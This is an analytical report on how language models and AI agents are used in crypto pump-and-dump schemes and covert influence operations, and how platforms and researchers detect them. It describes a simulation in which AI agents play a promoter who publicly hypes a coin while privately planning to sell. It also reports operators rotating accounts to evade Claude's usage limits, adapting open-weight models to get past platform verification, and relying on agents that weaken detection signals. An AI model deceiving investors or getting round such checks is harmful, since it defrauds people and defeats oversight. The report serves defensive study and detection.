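*Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su et al., 2026) describes a simulated exchange in which ten agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, filled every role in a pump. In one run, an agent playing a wealthy trader created a coin called MOON and privately asked a promoter for "community momentum". The promoter publicly predicted a three- to fivefold gain while privately planning its exit. An agent playing a small investor spent about $4,000 on the coin, citing the promoter's message.

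The researchers had written most of this plot in advance. In their prompts, they told the wealthy trader to launch a coin, recruit the promoter, attract small investors and get out, and the small investors to rely on confident social signals. They also supplied everyone's money. The outcome was less dramatic than the messages. The small investor sold half its coins in the next round, and its cash rose by slightly more than it had spent on all of them. The coin's creator had put about $15,000 into the trading pool at launch, and its cash rose by about $17,000 in the round when it finally sold, so most of that was probably its own money. Li, Su and colleagues do not claim that anyone in the simulation lost money because of the scheme.

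An agent can also learn to promote a position without being told to manipulate anyone. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, trained a trading program by rewarding it for increases in the value of its portfolio. The program could also choose how positive or negative to make its social media posts, which a small language model wrote. A second program read the posts and traded on their sentiment. The first program's average profit rose from about $533 to $803 when it could post.

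Byrd concludes that it had learned to manipulate the second program, but the losses do not fit that explanation very well. The second program lost only about $2.50 more on average, so nearly all of the extra $270 must have come from elsewhere, presumably the historical orders that the simulation replayed. Those orders could not react to anything, and the second program could not learn to distrust the posts. Byrd also tested the traders on the same hour of data used for training.

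Trading programs that do not use language provide clearer evidence of profit at followers' expense. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes simulations in which programs learned by trial and error and could plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, they bought enough to push the price above that value, then gradually sold. They did this without communicating, and their profits came from simulated momentum traders, who buy because a price is rising. Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets because a program cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That may be true of the manipulating programs, but the researchers had decided in advance that the momentum traders would keep following the price.

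Real markets contain people and programs that follow prices, and some may soon hand more of their decisions to agents that read social media. An organizer would then have less need to persuade individual buyers. If many owners used the same model with similar instructions, a message that worked on one agent might work on thousands, each able to spend its owner's money.

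## What happened when real campaigns used AI

The most detailed records of how real campaigns use language models come from the companies that make the models. OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine that used its Claude models. In most of these cases, AI helped a few people produce a lot of material, but it seldom brought them an audience.

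The table compares six of Anthropic's cases with three that OpenAI exposed in August and October 2026. The companies assigned the Breakout Scale categories themselves.

| Campaign | Who ran it | Assets and output | What AI did | Reach | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake local news on six continents | A French advertising agency | About 70 websites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts; 8,913 articles | Wrote and rewrote articles to a template | Category 2 | Anthropic's investigation |
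| Malaysian election platform | A technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 fake X accounts, one fake news site | Wrote the control software, rewrote news | Category 2 | Anthropic's internal detection |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | One person | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Wrote everything in batches, with little oversight | Category 3 | Anthropic's investigation |
| Russian state-media desks | Four users | Articles, captions and scripts for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Translated, edited and drafted | Not rated | Anthropic's internal detection |
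| Radio station in the Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking coordinator and local staff | Daily broadcasts and posts | Drafted scripts and contracts, scored staff | Category 4 | A tip from the project All Eyes on Wagner |
| Iranian exile movement | At least four media employees | A cloned Telegram account, networks of Instagram accounts | Wrote posts and held conversations | Category 2 | Anthropic's investigation |
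| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia | A fake think tank and linked Telegram channels | Wrote promotional posts | Low Category 3 | AI-written posts led OpenAI to the rest |
| "Dark Clark" | Operators in Russia and unwitting local staff | A research center, forged messages and audio | Mainly wrote internal reports | Category 5 | OpenAI identified its ChatGPT accounts |
| "Bogus Bylines" | Possibly an Iranian firm for hire | Seven fake journalists, almost 100 articles | Polished articles, drafted pitches to editors | Category 4 for articles, 2 for comments | OpenAI identified its ChatGPT accounts |

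### What the published cases leave out

These are only the campaigns that somebody caught, so those that hid well are missing. Most campaigns that ran on open-weight models are also missing, because no AI company can watch what people do with those models. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new rather than typical, so ambitious uses of AI are probably overrepresented.

AI companies can also see what a campaign produces much better than how many people it reaches. Anthropic can examine what a user asks Claude to write, but once the material is published, it has to search the web for matching text. It could not identify all the channels that published the Bangladeshi operator's videos, for example, so it may have missed a popular one. None of these investigations measured whether anyone changed their mind, and *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the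 effect of AI campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

Early bans make low engagement harder to interpret. Anthropic says it stopped the French network before it could build a real audience. But the operators created most of the commenting accounts in June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers campaigns it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network probably had at least four months to attract readers.

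The ratings are also somewhat inconsistent. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond those accounts' audiences. By the scale's definitions, that is closer to Category 2.

None of the influence campaigns used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so these cases are a poor guide to what those models could do for an operator. The share of published campaigns that failed is also a poor estimate of how often AI campaigns fail. Comparisons within a single campaign are more reliable, because both sides were discovered in the same way.

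### How much work AI took over

The clearest example of AI saving labour comes from Bangladesh. One person in Gaibandha District wrote a program that asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic found output equal to about 100 such batches. The operator turned the text into audio and video, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The stories supported the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and the operator wanted them simple enough for villagers with limited literacy. The operator rotated through 29 accounts to get around Claude's usage limits and avoid detection.

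The French agency, LKM Company, produced far more text. Claude wrote its articles to a fixed template, with links between them meant to raise the sites in search results. It often turned one real news story into several versions with opposite political slants for different countries. If a person needed half an hour to rewrite each article, the 8,913 articles would take about 4,460 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. At the $5.47 an hour in Musser's example, that work would cost about $24,000. An agency that would otherwise have paid French wages and hired translators for some 20 languages would have saved several times as much. But the articles drew little visible engagement, so LKM may have saved money on work worth very little.

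Claude also did some managerial work. The coordinator in the Central African Republic used it to draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and then had it score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. This made supervising the radio station's employees cheaper, but the station still needed them.

Three users linked to Iranian state institutions used Claude to produce doctrine manuals, systems of fake personas and lists of targets. Anthropic believes this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. That may overstate the saving, because an institution can use AI to write manuals it would never have paid anyone to write.

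The developers of the Malaysian platform used Claude differently, to write software. Their dashboards controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts and included a setting for the number of fake views each target should receive. One request was for a million views on an account belonging to Malaysia's prime minister. At the 2022 price of about ten euros for 90,000 fake views, a million would cost little more than $110, so this part of the platform automated something that was already cheap.

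The developers also used census data and millions of voter records to tailor messages to all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Paying people for that much local analysis would cost far more than $110. But Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign spread to real communities, and the *Levers of Political Persuasion* experiments suggest that tailoring adds little to a message's effect. The dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official, but these figures came from the developers and included the artificial likes and views.

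Two firms in Anthropic's report ran political manipulation alongside ordinary marketing. In Kenya, one person used the same method to promote shops and to produce batches of 50 posts praising a government minister. Anthropic rated the political campaign Category 1 because it stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond its own accounts and the local influencers it paid. But a marketer who already has the software and accounts can take on a political client at almost no extra cost. This could increase the number of small campaigns, even if each achieves little.

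### Elaborate campaigns that barely needed AI

Some of the most carefully built campaigns used little AI for their main content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to promote the institute on social media. They copied most of its research, which is even cheaper than generating it. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet, some with false authors. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute also listed at least three of the US think tank's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

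The institute's posts drew few views. The dozen Telegram channels that one operator made logos for did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Real names and copied research made the institute look authoritative, but OpenAI found little sign that this attracted readers.

People also did most of the work in "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI exposed in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October 2026. Its operators ran a research platform, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. They hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. These employees did much of the center's original research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

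The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, though they also used it to make some fake leaked documents. Some of the reports dealt with wages, hiring and firing (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). OpenAI concluded that the campaign resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the workflow easier.

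OpenAI may have seen only part of the AI use, because the operators could have made other material with other companies' models. A user in an earlier Russian-linked campaign, for example, used images from Google's Gemini. But the wages are good evidence that the operators still thought human researchers were worth paying for in 2026.

### Whose audience the campaigns used

A user from the Rybar-linked content farm that OpenAI named "Fish Food" asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Six of them later appeared on six different X accounts, which allows a rough comparison of their reach. The most popular received more than 150,000 views and the least popular received 57.

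The account behind the popular tweet had over 600,000 followers, about 725 times as many as the other account's 827. Its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The difference in followers accounts for most of that gap, and the remaining factor of about 3.6 could come from wording, X's ranking system or bought views. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but the same model wrote all of them at the same time, so the quality of the AI can hardly explain the gap in views.

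The operators at the Russian state-media desks had a large audience before they used Claude. One employee used it to produce captions and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts, and at least one item went on air. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to write stories for that outlet's Telegram channel and for RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Other outlets repeated the stories, so claims from one source seemed independently confirmed.

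Anthropic found that the material reached the largest real audience when state media distributed it. But it could not tell how much of the broadcasters' output had passed through Claude, so their total audience does not measure what AI added. The one Telegram post it matched exactly had about 2,000 views.

Operators without their own broadcaster can try to reach another outlet's audience. The Iranian users in "Bogus Bylines" invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict in about a dozen small and medium outlets. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little response. OpenAI found that campaigns aimed at established media appeared to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

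In two cases from February 2026, campaigns got articles into news outlets but attracted little attention on Facebook. In the first, a Russian-linked user wrote articles for African news sites, many of them under the name of a nonexistent scholar, Dr Manuel Godsin, whose byline OpenAI found on 53 articles. The campaign's largest known Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers. The second campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Regional news outlets published some of its articles, but its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI put both campaigns at the low end of Category 4.

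The Breakout Scale exaggerates this advantage because it does not measure readership. The Iranian articles often attracted few comments or reactions. Some placements also did not need an editor's approval. One of the fake journalists posted in the community section of the US website Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication.

Even so, language models may help more with media placement than with any other part of distribution. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had given the Iranian operators English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, as Bot Mutiny reported. A language model can also draft hundreds of pitches, and the operators need only a few editors to accept. This is a more promising use of generated text than adding comments to a crowded discussion, though editors may become more suspicious as fake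 contributors multiply.

Dark Clark reached Category 5, higher than any operation OpenAI had disrupted before. The operators said they sent an email in May 2026 that appeared to come from an education authority in Lima. It told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. If the operators' account is true, one forged email achieved more than most networks of fake accounts, and a person could have written it in a few minutes.

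The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the press coverage is better evidence than their reports. In Bolivia they released a fake recording of a water company employee apparently revealing that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government issued a denial, which shows that officials noticed the rumour but doesn't show how many people believed it.

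### Agents that ran every stage

In September 2026 *The New York Times* published an investigation of campaigns that relied far more on AI. US officials and security experts traced them to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). The groups adapted Chinese open-weight models to get past platforms' user verification safeguards. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled in the profiles and coordinated their messages. US officials described this as one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

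Such agents avoid the costs Musser estimates for having someone read every draft and for losing access when a model's developer closes an account.

The only case with figures had less impressive results. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, ran about 1,000 fake accounts that posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of an Israeli election. Its agents ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model. Co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 worked, so each working account cost about ten times the purchase price. The agents left comments to boost engagement, but Sellek said they were not very successful.

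Sellek also said that IntelEye did not run influence campaigns and had been doing defensive research, which gave him a reason to play down the results. But his figures are plausible, because most of the phone numbers that Dek and colleagues tried from one large vendor also failed. If most bought accounts fail, a better language model will not help much unless it can also keep accounts working.

Other operators have automated parts of this work with commercial models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes Chinese-linked accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to log in automatically and manage interactions across several platforms. One of their campaigns criticized data center construction in the United States. OpenAI considered the campaign significant because the operators were testing messages opposing AI infrastructure, not because it appeared to have shifted public opinion.

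The closest real counterpart to the experiments on persuasion by conversation came from people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exile movement. They had a shared agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. The agent then used a clone of his account to hold live political conversations with his contacts in Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they were not talking to him. The impersonators also sent a false news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

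Most strangers do not reply, but this approach avoids that problem because the agent uses relationships that a real person spent years building. Relying on those relationships also limits the campaign's size, because each new group of targets requires another trusted person to impersonate. Anthropic does not report whether the conversations changed anyone's opinion.

The movement's workspaces kept long-term files of approved sources and banned words, so the agent could produce material without a person directing each session. But a committee still approved content, and human correctors passed it up to managers. An organization that cares about its message may keep such checks even when dropping them would save money.

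### Fewer posts from Russian and Chinese accounts

Two Six Technologies, a US government contractor, reports in *More Sophistication, Less Slop* that inauthentic accounts promoting Russia and those promoting China both halved their posting on X between 2024 and 2026. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, with no major increase. If agents had made fake accounts much more productive, one might expect many more posts.

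Two Six trained machine learning models to find accounts that at least sometimes shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content without admitting any link to those governments. To count as inauthentic, an account also had to post automatically or misrepresent who was running it. On average, 86% of the models' flags were correct, and the models found 83% of the accounts they should have found.

The share of pro-Russian accounts' original posts that contained images more than quadrupled, and the median number of languages per account rose from two to six. Accounts in both groups posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. Two Six thinks the operators are probably using AI to translate posts and make them look better rather than to post more.

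That would make economic sense if writing had never been the main constraint. A typical account received one like, reply or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts, so doubling its output would have added almost no engagement. As with Fish Food, the few accounts with large followings did far better. An average of 15 pro-Russian accounts each year had tens of thousands of followers, and they received 17 to 22 engagements per post, some from other fake accounts but many from real ones.

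Agents could be common despite the fall in posting, because the models may fail to recognize agents that imitate people well. The 83% figure would not reflect such failures unless the test accounts included similar agents. The steady number of accounts is some evidence against many accounts having started to escape detection, but new agents might be going uncounted.

Two Six also left out "burner" accounts that spread a single narrative, and accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. Agents could produce both cheaply. The study would probably exclude IntelEye's accounts, most of the French agency's, and anything on Facebook or TikTok. So established Russian and Chinese networks may be posting less while newer operators experiment with agents elsewhere.

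### Scams and crypto pumps

There is little evidence about crypto pump-and-dump groups that use language models. None of the seven cases in OpenAI's February 2026 report was a pump-and-dump. The closest was "Date Bait", a scam probably run from Cambodia that targeted men in Indonesia with a fake dating service.

The scammers paid for social media ads aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him to Telegram. There, the scammers used both people working with ChatGPT and more automation. A human "mentor" eventually pressed the target to pay for increasingly expensive "missions". Staff also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay.

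The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure. Automation probably reduced the time staff spent on men who would never pay. But the scammers still had to buy advertisements to reach people, and OpenAI thinks those advertisements were a key reason people responded.

Another Cambodian operation used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and impersonation schemes, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI began investigating after receiving a lead from WhatsApp. Groups like this switch between stories as opportunities arise, so some could presumably promote a coin with the same staff and software.

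A pump group could use a Date Bait-style chatbot to recruit members and explain how to open an exchange account. But a recruit is usually worth far less to a pump group than a victim is to scammers, so the advertising would have to be extremely cheap.

The shortage of documented pumps that used AI is only weak evidence that pump groups avoid it. Their most important message may be just the name of a coin, which doesn't take a language model to write. An AI company would also find it hard to tell a request to promote a pump from a request for ordinary hype about a new coin, unless the user mentioned the plan to sell.

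## Detectability: what exposes a campaign and what agents would hide

AI companies found many of the campaigns in the previous section by reviewing their users' requests. They cannot do that with agents that run on open-weight models, so platforms, exchanges and outside researchers have to detect those campaigns from what the accounts do.

Investigators may be looking for a false message, a fake account, a coordinated group or the operator behind it, and finding one may not lead them to the others. Fact-checkers can test a message, but campaigns can use true statements, and honest people repeat false ones. A search for fake people would have missed the real employees Dark Clark hired in Latin America. A coordinated group may also be made up of fans or protesters. The operator is usually the hardest to find, because behaviour can link accounts without revealing who runs them, as with the Telegram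 channels that Perseus flagged.

### Rare fakes and false accusations

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. It flags 900 fakes and 9,990 real accounts, so only about one flagged account in 12 is fake. Because real accounts outnumber fakes 999 to 1, even a small error rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. For half of the flagged accounts to be fake, the detector could wrongly flag only 0.09% of real accounts.

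A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two are equally accurate and the platform acts only when both flag an account, it catches 810 fakes and wrongly acts against about 100 real users.

Evidence about groups can help even more. Suppose the fakes form 20 networks of 50 accounts, and the platform can tell which accounts belong together. Real accounts also form 19,980 groups of 50, such as clubs and offices. The platform flags a group if the original detector flags at least ten of its members. A fake network would have about 45 flagged members, and a real group would usually have one or none. If the detector's errors fall at random, practically no real group reaches ten, so the platform finds all 1,000 fakes and flags no real groups.

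But the errors are seldom random. Fans of the same band post the same links and slogans at the same hours, so a detector that is wrong about one of them is probably wrong about most of them. If 1% of the real groups behave like this, the platform again accuses 9,990 real users.

| Rule | Fakes found | Real users accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
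| Two detectors with unrelated errors | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Groups of 50, errors at random | 1,000 | Almost none | Almost 100% |
| Groups of 50, 1% of real groups look coordinated | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |

Evidence linking a group of accounts is most useful when it differs in kind from whatever made them look suspicious. If 50 accounts post similar slogans, learning that they also run on the same obscure software adds much more evidence than learning that they share a hashtag.

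### Pumps are easy to see and hard to stop

A pump's organizers have to tell a crowd what to buy, and the buying has to move the price. Both are visible within seconds, but that may be too late. The Borussia Dortmund coin peaked after 18 seconds of buying. To give a useful warning, a detector has to detect the organizers' own purchases before the announcement, the announcement itself, or the first burst of buying.

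*The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* tried to predict which coin a group would choose once it had announced the exchange and the hour. The average pump on Cryptopia had 296 candidate coins. The model used each coin's market value, age, earlier pumps, and prices and trading volumes up to an hour before the start. The researchers trained it on 60 pumps, tuned it on the next 60 and tested it on the 60 after that. In the test, it flagged nine coins, all of which were pumped, but missed the other 51. The researchers had chosen a strict cutoff because they wanted a profitable trading strategy. A regulator could lower the cutoff to find more pumps, but this would also produce some false alarms.

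The two most useful clues were a coin's market value and its price change between two hours and one hour before the pump. The price change fits the evidence that organizers buy in advance.

That trace seems to become clearer just before a pump starts. Bolz, Patsias and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Machine Learning Detection of Telegram-Based Pump-and-Dump Schemes*, examined 43 pumps on the exchange Poloniex. For each pump, they ranked the target and 50 randomly chosen coins by how far each coin's recent trades and pending orders departed from its own recent average. Twenty seconds before the pump, the target was among the top five in 24 of the 43 cases, or 56%. Picking five of the 51 coins at random would have included the target about 10% of the time.

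The success rate was only 19% a minute before the pump. Even at 20 seconds, at least four of the five coins on the list are wrong, and nobody could check them by hand in the time left. An exchange that lists hundreds of coins would also be harder to search than a sample of 51.

The detector in *The Doge of Wall Street* identifies a pump after the buying starts. Pump members rush to buy at whatever price sellers ask, so a single order may use up several sellers' offers at once. The researchers called these "rush orders" and, because Binance's records don't label them, inferred them from trades completed in the same millisecond. They divided trading into 25-second intervals and trained a model on recent changes in rush orders, volume, prices and the number of trades.

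In a test on 317 pumps, the detector found 91.2% of them, and 98.2% of its alarms were correct. With five-second intervals, it found only 72.9% of the pumps. On the same data, 52% of the alarms from an older detector that used hourly prices and volumes were correct, even at its strictest setting.

The 98.2% would probably be much lower in everyday use, for the same reason as in the example of the million accounts. The test covered only the day of each pump and the days on either side, so pumps were far more common in the test than in normal trading. The results imply about five false alarms in roughly 900 days of trading, counting each coin's days separately. Binance had 385 markets in November 2018, so at the same error rate there would have been about two false alarms a day across those markets. *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* found only about one announced pump on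 Binance every four days.

This rough estimate may be too pessimistic, since markets are probably calmer when there is no pump nearby. Some of the false alarms may also have been real pumps. When the researchers ran the detector on their remaining data, it flagged 86 events that they could not link to any announcement. They believe virtually all of these were pumps by private groups or by organizers who had deleted their messages, but their only evidence was the trading pattern.

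Reading the announcement could save some of those seconds. For *PumpSense*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) collected 283,017 messages from 39 Telegram groups and identified 2,246 pump announcements by hand. They trained detectors on the earlier messages and tested them on the most recent fifth. A simple model that counts words and phrases found 88% of the announcements, and 71% of its alarms were correct. It took 9.4 microseconds per message. A larger language model took about 5,000 times as long and found fewer of the announcements (78%), but more of its alarms were correct (89%).

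The warning would come later than the microsecond figure suggests. In the main test, the detector processed each message together with the five before it and the five after it, and those later messages do not exist yet when the organizers name the coin. Versions limited to earlier messages appear to have done nearly as well, so the method could probably work live.

The system must also identify the coin named in the message. Looking for known abbreviations failed on all 420 test announcements, because some coins have abbreviations that are also ordinary words, such as FOR and AT. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, named the right coin in 96% of cases. But it took about two seconds, and the first purchase in the Borussia Dortmund pump came within one second.

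All 39 groups were known to organize pumps. In the test, the simple model wrongly flagged about one in 370 ordinary messages. At that rate, a search through 20 million messages would produce about 54,000 false alarms, although conversations about other subjects would probably produce fewer.

Moura, Paoletti and colleagues did search that widely in *Don't You Know, Pump it Up! Investigating Cryptocurrency Manipulation in Telegram-Driven Activity* (2027), a conference paper released in September 2026. They searched more than 20 million messages, sent in 14,499 public channels between July 2021 and July 2022, for mentions of about 17,000 coins. Because some coins have names like Jesus or Trump, they used a language model to remove messages that used a coin's name in another sense. They found 9,799 bursts in which a coin was mentioned far more often than on nearby days.

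Only 302 of these bursts coincided with a sudden jump in price or trading volume. The researchers then compared each coin with Bitcoin and with coins tied to the dollar to exclude market-wide moves, which left 120. They classed 47 of these as potential pumps because the price lost more than 70% of its gain or trading volume fell below 30% of its peak. In the other 73, the new price mostly held. The classification relied on price and trading patterns, and nobody confirmed that organizers were behind the 47.

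Messages about the potential pumps did not differ from those about the lasting price moves on six measures of language, such as certainty and talk of rewards, but they came earlier relative to the price peak. The median message came about four minutes before the peak in a potential pump. In the lasting price moves it came more than 14 minutes after the peak, which suggests that people were reacting to the price. The timings overlap a great deal, so the timing of a single message is weak evidence of a pump.

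Wording was a much better signal for Mahrous and Di Pietro than for Moura and colleagues, probably because Mahrous and Di Pietro were looking for instructions to members, which have to be clear. A phrase like "minutes left" appeared in 41% of the passages around an announcement and 2% of the rest. Moura and colleagues mostly saw talk in public channels, less than a tenth of which were devoted to cryptocurrency. Unlike instructions, promotion aimed at outsiders works best if it looks like ordinary enthusiasm.

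### Linking the accounts in an influence operation

Researchers detect influence operations by looking for accounts that behave more alike than strangers normally would. These operations have no countdown or price jump to look for. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) points out that their accounts also may not follow or reply to one another, so a map of friendships can miss them.

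Researchers look for coordinated campaigns by building a similarity network of accounts. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) describe the usual steps in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*. Researchers list what each account has shared, such as links, hashtags or other people's posts. They give rare items more weight, since two accounts that share an obscure link have more in common than two that share a popular one. Then they compare the lists for every pair of accounts, connect the pairs that score high and discard the weak connections. The clusters that remain are possible campaigns.

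The result depends on what researchers count as acting together. *Setting the clock* (2026) describes the time window as a filter that determines whether similar behaviour looks like coordination or coincidence. In one of its tests, *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) counts only re-shares made within ten seconds of the original post, whereas *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) compares texts posted up to a day apart. A short window misses accounts that take turns posting, while a long one links unrelated users who have seen the same news.

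Comparing campaign accounts with ordinary users can change a study's conclusion. Earlier studies had suggested that different governments' operations on Twitter were working together. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* added ordinary accounts as a control group and found no statistical evidence of such cooperation, according to *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026).

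Iannucci and colleagues asked when it is possible to find a campaign at all. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same items, they measured the average time between the two accounts' actions. They then shuffled the times 100 times to see how often chance alone would bring the accounts as close together. The result is a score that averages zero for unrelated accounts, with a standard deviation of one. A campaign's signal is the average score among its own pairs. If *k* campaign accounts are hidden among *n* accounts in total, and *k* is less than about 1.4 times the square root of *n*, a fast search needs a signal of roughly:

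**√n / (k − 1)**

A network of 1,000 accounts among a million must have a signal of about 1 to be detected, whereas a network of 100 must have a signal of about 10. In the operations the researchers measured, the average signal was between 0.4 and 3.4, depending on how they defined chance, so the smaller network would usually escape. Searching every possible group of 100 accounts could in theory detect a much weaker signal, but it would take too long. If investigators can first narrow the search to, say, 10,000 accounts that discussed a particular subject, they can detect a network of 100 with a signal of only about 1.

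Searches that combined all seven kinds of behaviour recovered the operations less well than the best searches of a single kind. In theory, combining seven equally strong and independent kinds would cut the necessary signal by a factor of 2.6. But the average pair of connected accounts had only 1.3 of the seven kinds in common, and different parts of an operation did different things.

Iannucci and colleagues tested detection methods on 26 operations that Twitter had removed, mixed with ordinary accounts. They scored each search from 0 to 1, where a high score means that it found most of the operation and little else. Their best method, which was based on who re-shared the same posts, had a median score of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods. The researchers made the task easier by specifying how many accounts to find. Even in cases their theory classed as easy, the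 method typically found only 34% to 38% of an operation's accounts.

The searches nearly always found a tightly connected group, whether or not it was the campaign. When the researchers combined all kinds of behaviour, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the group belonged to the campaign. Genuine groups like the fan clubs in the earlier example are evidently common. A dense cluster in a network diagram is a reason to investigate, but poor evidence of manipulation on its own.

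Pote and colleagues used the same 26 operations but did not give their method the number of accounts to find. They ranked accounts by how many kinds of suspicious similarity they shared with another account. In the median operation, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 56% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. When they added the apps accounts used to post, this rose to 64%.

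Neither test gives much direct evidence about AI agents, because Twitter removed all these operations between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Iannucci and colleagues' results also suggest that the campaigns were fairly careless. The searches worked best with the crudest definition of chance, under which even daily routines and reactions to the news count as suspicious. Such a search succeeds only if the campaign accounts aren't imitating ordinary people's schedules. Twitter may have caught mainly the operations that didn't imitate them, in which case the scores overstate how well the searches would detect even careful human operators.

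### Which signals agents weaken

Agents would affect some of the evidence much more than the rest.

| Signal | What agents change | Who else produces it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | They can write every post afresh | People sharing a slogan or petition | Anyone |
| Timing | They can keep human hours, but a pump's buyers must still act together | People reacting to the same news | Anyone |
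| Common purpose | Very little | Genuine supporters | Anyone with enough data |
| Shared infrastructure | Little, and more accounts need more of it | Customers of the same software or phone company | Mostly the platforms |
| Money flows | Almost nothing | Clients of the same exchange or agency | Banks, exchanges and investigators |
| Market moves | Almost nothing | Traders reacting to real news | Anyone with trading data |

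Language models weaken copied wording more than any other signal, and some investigations have depended on it. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) looked for accounts with similar re-shares, hashtags, links, images or wording. After the researchers removed weak connections, only re-shares and wording still linked any accounts. Many of the wording clusters were groups of accounts posting the same template, which an operation with a language model would not need.

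Detectors can compare meaning instead of exact words, as the TikTok study does. But real users who agree also say similar things, so this method links more of them to one another. The researchers kept only the strongest connections to avoid accusing these users, and accepted that they would miss some of the campaign.

A common purpose is harder to disguise, because a campaign's accounts have to support the same candidate, attack the same person or promote the same coin. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, agents mostly re-shared their teammates' posts even when they did not know who their teammates were. That pattern would show up in a similarity network even if the posts had no wording in common, but so would a candidate's genuine supporters. Re-shares can therefore help investigators find a group, but they need other evidence to show that it is fake.

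Infrastructure can help expose a campaign, because every post has to come from some device or program and each account needs a phone number or email address. Pote and colleagues studied the apps behind 43 operations on Twitter. They found that operations in a dozen countries had posted through 48 apps whose names all began with "erased", which suggests that the operators rented the same service. In another case, two sets of Internet Research Agency accounts with no overlap spread the same invented stories, one through a tool called "masss post4" and the other through "masss post5".

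Infrastructure can also be misleading. One cluster in the same study joined Turkish and Russian accounts only because some of each used Hootsuite, a popular program for scheduling posts. X no longer shows which app sent a post, so researchers cannot repeat the study on newer campaigns. The company can presumably still see that information, along with phone numbers and login records, which gives it a large advantage over outsiders in finding agents.

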